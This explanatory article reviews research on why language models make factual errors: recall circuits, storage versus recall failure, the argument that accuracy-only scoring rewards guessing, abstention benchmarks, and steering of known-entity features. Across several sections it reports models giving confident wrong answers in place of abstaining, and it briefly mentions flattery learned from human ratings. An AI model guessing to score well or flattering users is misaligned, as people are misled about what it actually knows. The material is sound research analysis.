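# Do the factual errors of language models share one mechanism or have several?

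## What a factual error is and where it can arise in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and the training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. The parameters hold whatever the model retains of that writing. When a user asks where a singer grew up and provides no document or search tool, the answer has to come from the parameters.

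A factual error is a false assertion about the world in a model's output. Many research papers call such errors hallucinations, though definitions of the word differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it to mean plausible falsehoods. They asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

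A language model can give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may not have stored the fact at all, or may have stored it in a form that this question doesn't retrieve, and an accuracy score counts both as the same error. A missing fact calls for more training text or a bigger model, while an unreachable one calls for later training that improves access. One remedy might therefore work for all factual errors if they share one mechanism, meaning one internal process that produces them. If they have several, a general remedy will fix only some errors, and average accuracy won't show which ones.

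### The parts of a model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For instance, the name Pietro Mennea can break into the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head computes a weight for every earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current one. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one token at a time and take nothing from its neighbours. Both parts add to what is already there, so that for any token

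new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. Anything that influences the answer must therefore reach the last token.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case in which a model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the "Jordan" token. An MLP layer combines the two into a single internal marker for the basketball player. The weights attached to that marker then activate "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Another head copies this information to the last token, and the model outputs "basketball". Beckmann adds that the model forms the links in its weights during training, and that some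 of them are false. The model would retrieve a false link through the same steps.

### Three steps of recall

The standard account of this process comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the company is the subject, ownership is the relation and "Apple" is the attribute. In the version later researchers usually repeat, early layers add many facts about the subject to its hidden state. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the last token, and upper layers extract the one attribute that completes the prompt.

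Geva and colleagues divide the steps slightly differently. In their second step, the relation reaches the last token. In their third, attention heads use the relation to extract the attribute from the subject, so carrying and extracting happen together. This matters when a study places an error "at the extraction step", which may or may not include carrying.

They tested two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), on about 1,200 prompts each. To test enrichment, they translated the hidden state at the subject's last token into vocabulary words and kept the fifty highest-ranked. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. In the later layers, close to half of the fifty words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token cut this share by about 88 per cent in GPT-2, whereas switching off attention cut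 it by less than 30 per cent.

To trace how information moves, they blocked the last token's attention to the subject across a window of layers. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by as much as 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect came in earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the last token first. As for extraction, in 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts the update from attention in at least one layer already pointed to the final answer. That answer ranked, on average, about thousandth in the subject's own hidden state, so the attention heads were selecting it from among many higher-ranked candidates.

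Nearly a third of the prompts showed no such attention event. More importantly, Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, so the account describes correct completions. Applying it to errors requires separate evidence.

It also does not carry over unchanged to other models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Their methods at first gave conflicting results: restoring early attention in a damaged run brought the right answer back, but severing those layers did little harm. A blunter method, setting the output to zero, confirmed that attention mattered.

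Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject must pass through before the model can answer. The set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about eight in Qwen3 8B, and the layers were often not consecutive. For roughly four facts in five, they could also make the model give the same answer using a second, deeper set. It is unknown whether the models ever use these backup routes in normal operation.

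Facts may be stored somewhere other than the MLP layers. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model on random facts and found that the facts were stored in the subjects' vectors, while the MLP acted as a general-purpose selector. The same frozen MLP could handle entirely new facts when the subject vectors were suitably reset. This was a toy model, and large models may work differently. Enrich, carry, extract is still a useful outline of recall, but which component performs each step needs to be checked for each model.

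### Six ways to get one question wrong

In an invented example, a Swedish politician called Edda Rosvall was born in Kalmar, served one term as deputy fisheries minister, and spent her whole career in Gothenburg. A user asks a model which city she was born in, and the model names the wrong one.

Perhaps the training text never gave her birthplace, or gave it once in passing, and nothing in the parameters links her to Kalmar. This is a storage failure. The model answers "Stockholm", a fair guess for a Swedish politician.

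In a recall failure, the model has stored the fact but the question does not bring it out. Identifying one requires a test that shows the fact is present. Calderon and colleagues give the model the text that leads up to the fact in its original source. If the model continues with the right answer, "Kalmar", but answers "Stockholm" to the question alone, it has the fact and fails to recall it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which the experimenters supply only the first token of the right answer. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were several tokens long, while random or incorrect openings did not help. Some of those corrections may come from better guessing, since few Swedish cities begin with "Kal".

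If the answer is "Gothenburg", the mistake is probably an association error, in which the model gives a wrong answer because it has learned a strong link between that answer and the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the real-world example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names so often occur together. For facts that change with the date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) locates the competition between answers in both the subject's hidden state and the last token, with contributions that are roughly additive.

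The error could also arise in the mechanism that determines whether the model answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the company's model Claude that declines questions by default. A known-entity signal, which is internal activity that marks a name as familiar, switches off this refusal. Rosvall's name appears in many lists of ministers. If the signal responds to her name when the model holds no other information about her, it switches off the refusal and the model guesses.

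Errors can also come from completion pressure, the pull to give a plausible answer because the prompt or the text already written calls for one. For example, the user may have demanded a single word, or the model may have already written "Edda Rosvall was born in the city of", after which "I don't know" would be ungrammatical. Anthropic saw a pull of this kind in a model that had begun to give bomb-making instructions and refused only after finishing the sentence. That case involved dangerous content, so it makes the same effect on facts plausible but doesn't establish it.

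Finally, the model may fail to abstain, meaning to decline or say that it does not know, even though its internal state reflects the uncertainty. Suppose it gives Stockholm a probability of 30 per cent, Malmö 25 and Uppsala 20. If the model were well calibrated, answers it gave a probability of 30 per cent would be right about 30 per cent of the time, so the probabilities would show how likely the answer was to be wrong. But the user sees only "Stockholm", stated without qualification. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score models. A right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

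These six can occur together, and in most cases more than one would have to. Storage failure, recall failure and association error explain why the model did not answer "Kalmar". The other three explain why it gave another city instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, so a confident error needs at least one cause from each group. Rosvall's wrong birthplace could result from a storage failure, a misfiring known-entity signal and completion pressure together.

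Some of the six may turn out to be the same thing. A misfiring known-entity signal might just be how a model fails to abstain. An association error may be a recall failure in which we can identify the answer that was recalled instead, since a model can store both Kalmar and Gothenburg. Even the distinction between storage and recall is blurry. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) treats a model as a memory of limited size and separates facts that it never covered from facts that it stored too lossily to recall correctly. A lossily stored fact may pass a lenient test and fail a strict one, so whether it counts as stored can depend on the test.

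### What "one mechanism" could mean

The claim that all errors have one mechanism can refer to three levels, and people slide between them.

"One mechanism" can mean one cause in training. Kalai and colleagues argue for something close to this. They claim that the statistical objective of training would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true, and that the usual scoring then helps those errors persist. Their argument does not depend on how the model works inside, so it cannot show that all errors arise the same way there. A single pressure in training could well produce several different internal faults.

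"One mechanism" can mean a single internal process, in which the same components do the same work whenever the model errs. This is the strictest sense of the phrase and uses "mechanism" in its proper meaning. Cheang and colleagues dispute that errors share one mechanism in this sense. Their evidence suggests that only errors based on a learned link to the subject follow nearly the same path as correct recall.

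"One mechanism" can also mean one behavioural pattern, where errors look alike from outside. For instance, the answers may vary when the user repeats the question, or the errors may cluster on obscure subjects. A shared pattern would help catch errors whatever their cause, but it would be weak evidence of a shared process, since different faults can easily look the same in the output.

### Three tests and the tools for them

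Do the errors use the same components? Answering this takes intervention, which means altering something during a run and watching the output. In patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other at a chosen layer and token, and see whether the answer follows. In a knockout they block or zero a component. Steering adds or removes a direction in the hidden state:

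new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

An intervention can show that a component affects the answer, which observation alone cannot. But removing a component that matters may change nothing, because the model may have backup routes like those Hochman and colleagues found. Steering can also push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added vectors about twice as long as the typical hidden state at the same layer. Steering this strong shows that a direction *can* control refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the direction does so in normal use.

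To check whether the errors leave the same detectable signature, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read some property, such as whether the answer is right, from hidden states. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no such labels, is an auxiliary network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, or feature, tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that respond to familiar names but not to unfamiliar ones. They found a feature that responds to "Michael Jordan" and a different feature that responds to "Michael Joordan".

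Researchers commonly grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A single AUROC computed over several kinds of error can mislead, because a detector that is excellent on one kind and useless on another can still get a fairly high score.

All of this evidence is correlational. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information that correlates with correct answers, but not what that information is or whether the model uses it. Models answer more accurately about famous people, so a probe that had only learned to detect fame would look like a detector of truth. One way to find out more is to intervene, as Ferrando and colleagues did when they steered the model with the features they had found.

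One way to compare kinds of error is to test whether the same fix works on them. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, argue that separating errors where the model lacks the answer from errors where it has the answer helps reduce them. If so, the distinction is useful whatever circuits produce the errors. A fix must also be judged by how many correct answers it loses, because training a model to refuse every question would remove all its errors along with all its correct answers. If a fix works on one kind of error but not another, that is good evidence that the two differ in a way that matters. A fix that works on both is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism, since it may act downstream of two separate faults.

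## Training and scoring as a common cause, and how often released models abstain

The strongest theoretical case for a single cause is Kalai and colleagues' argument that training produces factual errors and scoring preserves them. They support the claim about training with a proof about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The claim about scoring concerns post-training, in which developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on released models.

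### From writing statements to judging them

The proof reduces the problem of generating valid statements to the problem of sorting valid statements from errors. It considers all the plausible statements on some subject, such as every sentence that gives a person a birthday. Of these, |V| are valid and the other |E| are errors. A base model assigns each statement a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the errors.

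Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and so are valid, while the other half are a random selection of errors. The task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test without further training: look up the probability the model gives to a statement, and count the statement as valid if the probability is above 1/|E|. This rule sorts some share of the statements wrongly. Call that share m, for misclassification. Kalai and colleagues prove that

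err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the cut-off and the total probability they have in the training text.

The inequality follows from the two ways a model can fail the sorting test. It can accept a false statement, which means it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and this adds directly to its error rate. It can also reject a true statement, which means it gives too little probability to something the training text contains. The missing probability must then go to other statements. Little of it can go to other valid statements below the cut-off, because there are few of them, and little can go to statements above the cut-off if δ is small. The rest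 must go to false statements, which also raises the error rate.

Suppose a model has to give the birthdays of 100 people, and the training text always states a date for each of them. The model has learned 80. For the other 20 it has no information, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or 0.0055 (with questions involved, the counts are per question). For the 20 unknown people, each date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364. The model therefore rejects their true birthdays along with the false ones. It misjudges 20 per cent of the valid half of the test and nothing in the other half, so m is 0.10. It is also calibrated, so δ is zero, and

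err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 0.0055 − 0 = 0.1945

The model guesses wrong 364 times out of 365 on a fifth of the questions, so its actual error rate is 19.9 per cent, very close to the bound.

The model could avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know" for the 20 people. This is consistent with the inequality, because the model would then put a fifth of its probability on a phrase that the training text never used, which would raise δ to 0.2 and bring the right-hand side below zero. So a base model can avoid the errors that the bound would otherwise require, but only by departing from the text it is learning to imitate.

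Pretraining tends to reduce that departure. Kalai and colleagues show that multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off by a common factor changes the training loss at a rate equal in size to δ. If δ is not zero, the model can therefore lower its loss by rescaling, and training will tend to push it that way. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

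### Facts that appear once

The birthday example assumed that 20 facts were missing. To estimate how many will be missing, Kalai and colleagues count singletons, which are questions whose answer appears exactly once among the N statements in the training text. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. The statistical idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher's log contains many species that appear only once, the birdwatcher has probably missed many others, and the fraction of sightings that are of those species estimates the chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet in the log.

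For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with at least 99 per cent probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. That is a fair summary only for very large N. With a million statements, the third term is 0.118 and the guaranteed error rate is below 8 per cent. With 100 million, the term shrinks to 0.015 and the guarantee rises to about 18 per cent. They also prove that some calibrated learner would do no worse than about 20 per cent in that second case, so no general proof could push the guarantee much higher.

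The learner in the second proof can memorise every fact it has seen, including the singletons, which it saw only once. Its errors come from facts it never saw, and the proof uses the singletons only to estimate how many of those there are. The result therefore concerns storage failure and does not imply that models get singletons wrong. This part of the theory extends a 2024 result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers.

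### How far the proof reaches

Kalai and colleagues name several reasons besides missing facts why a model can fail the sorting test. One is a poor model, and their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It can use only the words "out of", so it gives the same probabilities in both cases and must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

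*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives letter counting as a modern example of error. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 over ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The paper also lists other sources of error, including problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, questions unlike anything in the training text, and falsehoods that the model copied from that text.

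All of these raise m, so the same inequality applies to all of them, but the fixes would differ. Someone trying to fix a model that copies a conspiracy theory would clean the training text, while adding more text would help if the model gets a birthday wrong because the text doesn't include it.

The inequality also depends only on the probabilities of finished answers. Suppose a model has stored Edda Rosvall's birthplace but fails to recall it when asked. It then gives "Kalmar" a low probability, as it would if it had never stored the fact. Storage failure and recall failure can produce identical values of m and err, so the proof is not evidence that they are the same mechanism. The proof also does not rely on models writing one token at a time, which suggests that errors would occur even without completion pressure, though Kalai and colleagues allow that a particular architecture can add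 errors.

Some of the assumptions are harmless. One is that the training text contains no errors, and relaxing it would probably make the model worse. The assumption that limits the result is calibration, which Kalai and colleagues defend for base models but explicitly not for finished products. To show that errors are not inevitable, they describe a program with a database of questions and a calculator, which answers what it can look up or compute and otherwise says "I don't know". In the 2026 version, they add that aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense, since such models should decline to answer where the training text would have supplied an answer.

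*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents this account alongside two alternative explanations. In the first, Xu and colleagues (2024) count any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer as a hallucination, and prove that no model can avoid mismatches on every possible input. Much of the apparent contradiction with the database example seems to depend on whether "I don't know" counts as a mismatch.

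The second alternative is a bigger problem for a single-cause theory. Developers train assistants on human ratings, and raters prefer responses that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues (2024), whom Müller and colleagues cite, found the resulting flattery in five deployed assistants. Even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining, a model could still learn from such ratings to agree with a user's false belief, so the ratings would be a separate cause of error.

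### Why guessing pays

Post-training could remove many errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame its limited success on scoring that gives no credit for abstaining. When only correct answers earn points, a model that gives Stockholm a 30 per cent chance of being Rosvall's birthplace has an expected score of 0.3 points if it answers "Stockholm" and zero if it abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

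They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns zero. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.) A model that is 80 per cent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60 per cent it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. The guess of Stockholm, at 30 per cent, would have an expected score of −1.8.

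| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% sure | At 60% sure | At 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The rule discourages a wrong answer only when the model's confidence in it is below t. Suppose a strong association between Rosvall and Gothenburg leads the model to give Gothenburg a 90 per cent chance. If t = 0.75, a model following the rule would answer Gothenburg and be wrong. Better incentives would not prevent that error, at least until the model learned that its confidence in such cases was too high. A copied falsehood could persist for the same reason.

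The causal account also has a gap, since Kalai and colleagues concede in a blog post on the paper that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They propose an indirect effect, in which developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores and so end up keeping the ones that guess. This is plausible, and they give an example from OpenAI's own products. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, so a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put it first.

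When Kalai and colleagues wrote the scoring rule into the question, GPT-5-mini went from the less accurate of the two models to the more accurate. It had evidently not been answering some questions that it would have got right. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge, because it also depends on how often the model guesses.

Their main experiment used four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model the SimpleQA questions, first without a scoring rule and then with rules corresponding to the four thresholds in the table. They also tried a simple fix, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Without a stated rule, the fix cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, it beat the unmodified model for every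 model and every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.)

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, so at least some of their wrong answers depended on how they interpreted the task. But they still abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the fix, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to everything. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that a model was right on fewer than three in four of the questions it attempted. The experiment changed the instructions but not the training, so it shows that models respond to stated incentives, but not that past scoring made them guess.

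### What the released models do

A benchmark can separate knowledge from willingness to answer only if it counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6,000 difficult questions in 42 topics, from law to software. The models had no search tools and were told in the prompt to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. Another model graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

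The benchmark has three main measures. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The net score, which its creators first called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. The "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

so its denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. People often take this last figure for the share of all answers that are false, and it can be several times larger. In the current results, published as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12 per cent of the questions wrong. Measured against the 21 per cent that it does not get right, those same errors amount to a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent.

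The table below converts published scores into shares of all questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the benchmark, removed questions that had become too easy. The last row comes from the resulting version 1.1, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Results from | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partly right or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
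| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1, late 2026 | 79 | 12 | 9 |

Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 10 percentage points more of them than Grok 4 did. The two Gemini models differ more. Artificial Analysis recorded almost the same accuracy for both, but a net score of 16 for the older model and 33 for the newer one, which means the newer model made little more than half as many errors.

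In that second pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about a fifth fewer full answers than its predecessor, but its accuracy fell by only one point from 56 per cent. If it had about the same knowledge and had abstained at random, its accuracy would have fallen to around 45 per cent. Nearly all the answers it dropped therefore seem to have been wrong, which means that something in the model distinguished them from the right ones. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not come from a controlled comparison, and the two models may differ in other ways that Google has not described.

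OpenAI made a similar change later in the year. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Sol's rate means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 92 per cent of the time, even though the prompt asks models to abstain when unsure.

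Accuracy and the hallucination rate can also rise together, which is easy to miss in a single headline number. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 per cent between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. The newer model answered more questions, gaining about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points of net score over Opus 4.8 even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

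At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis lists hallucination rates of 4 per cent for two Google models from late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. They can be wrong on at most about 4 per cent of all the questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But their net scores are no higher than 64, which, with so few errors, puts their accuracy at roughly two-thirds or less, well below Fable's 79 per cent. The published rates don't show whether the two models know less than Fable or withhold answers that they would have got right, as GPT-5-mini did.

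### Do knowledge and abstention have separate causes?

Size seems to affect accuracy and hallucination rate differently. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between size and accuracy. But a model does not have to be large to have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reported that in September 2026 the lowest rate on the benchmark, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The leading models are far larger and had much higher rates.

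A low hallucination rate alone does not show that the small model is good at recognising what it doesn't know. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have placed it fourth out of 36 models in the original results, since only three scored above zero. To show that a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, one has to show that it abstains on the questions it would get wrong and answers the ones it would get right. The Gemini comparison offers some evidence of that.

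Training a model to reason at length before answering clearly reduces some errors, as the letter-counting example shows. But the released models give no sign that it dependably improves abstention, even though it gives a model time to notice that it is unsure. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, yet o4-mini guesses at nearly everything while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer. The four models that scored below zero under the larger penalties were also reasoning models. If developers reward a reasoning model only when its final answer is right, the scoring argument applies directly to that training, which gives the model no incentive to answer "I don't know".

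Giving a model more time to reason, as distinct from training it to reason, also seems to have little effect on abstention. When Fable 5.2 goes from high to maximum effort, its accuracy in Artificial Analysis' results rises from 77 to 79 per cent and its share of wrong answers falls from about 13 to 12 per cent. Isolating the effect of reasoning training would require comparing the same model before and after that training, but these figures compare finished products that differ in many other ways.

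Deciding whether to answer may require a model both to estimate how likely it is to be right and to act on that estimate. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, measured the two separately in 14 models. They wrote 3,000 questions that the models should have been unable to answer reliably, about invented entities, events after the end of the training data, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. They measured restraint as the share of responses in which the model abstained or hedged. When a model answered without hedging, they asked for its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared this with whether the answer was right.

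How often the models abstained varied widely, and those that abstained more were not reliably better calibrated. A model can therefore abstain often and still give confidence levels that poorly match how often its answers are right. Fourteen models are few for a correlation, and Şenol and colleagues say much uncertainty remains. They also excluded any response that used reasoning, so the result may not apply to the way people now mostly use models.

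Together with the paired comparisons, this makes it hard to attribute a model's error rate to a single quantity that training raises or lowers. A model's factual knowledge and its readiness to answer can change independently, and a developer can change that readiness greatly between versions. The benchmarks can separate these two factors but can't distinguish kinds of error, because they count all wrong answers alike. They also can't show whether Sol had no internal signal that it lacked the answer, or had one and answered anyway. Finding out requires examining what happens inside a model when a prompt contains an unfamiliar name.

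## Circuit and steering studies of known-entity recognition

A language model's hidden states differ measurably depending on whether a question names someone famous or someone unfamiliar. Several research groups have identified features behind this difference and altered them to test whether they determine if the model answers. If these features wrongly mark an obscure person as known, that could explain a confident answer about that person. It is less clear that an error in these features could explain a wrong answer about someone famous.

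### How familiarity appears inside a model

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that respond to familiarity rather than to a topic such as basketball. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2 and 9 billion parameters), complete sentences about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They then repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

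They then read each sparse autoencoder feature at the last token of the name and gave it a score:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

For features that detect unknown entities, the score is the share of unknown entities that activate the feature minus the share of known ones that do. A known-entity feature that is active on 90 per cent of known films and 15 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.75 for films, but it might do badly on songs. The researchers therefore ranked the features of each kind by their lowest score across the four entity types and selected the top one. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the selected known-entity feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity feature was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on "20 Angry Men".

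A feature like this might only detect odd-looking names. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this on 12 models from four families, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones whose names had about the same number of tokens. In the largest model of each family, a probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of the name reached 0.79 at best, so spelling may explain some of the signal, but not all of it.

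The signal also seems to affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract attributes from a name attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature at the name reduced that attention, even when the model knew the entity, while adding the known-entity feature increased it. The unknown-entity feature had subtler effects in the 9B model.

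One signal may therefore influence both whether a model recalls a fact and whether it answers at all. If the unknown-entity feature fired by mistake on Edda Rosvall, the model might fail to extract a birthplace it had stored. The experiment makes this kind of recall failure plausible but doesn't show how often it happens, because it measured attention under steering, not the causes of natural errors.

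### Turning refusal on and off

The known-entity and unknown-entity features came from the base version of Gemma 2, which has no training as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues added them to the chat version while it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. With the unknown-entity feature added, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question, whatever the type of entity. With the known-entity feature added, it declined slightly less often than it did without steering. In one example, it declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown before steering but invented an answer afterward.

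They also edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence about how the model normally works than adding a very long vector, because it removes something the model was using. The 9B model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the refusal itself in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They built a substitute model in which 30 million features replaced the MLP layers. For a given prompt, they could then compute how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the real model. They tested it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in Haiku.

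They first asked Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. Features related to sport promoted an answer that named one, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger opposing effect. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so it appears to be on by default. A set of "unknown name" features increased its activity further.

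When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan's sport, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made Haiku give replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

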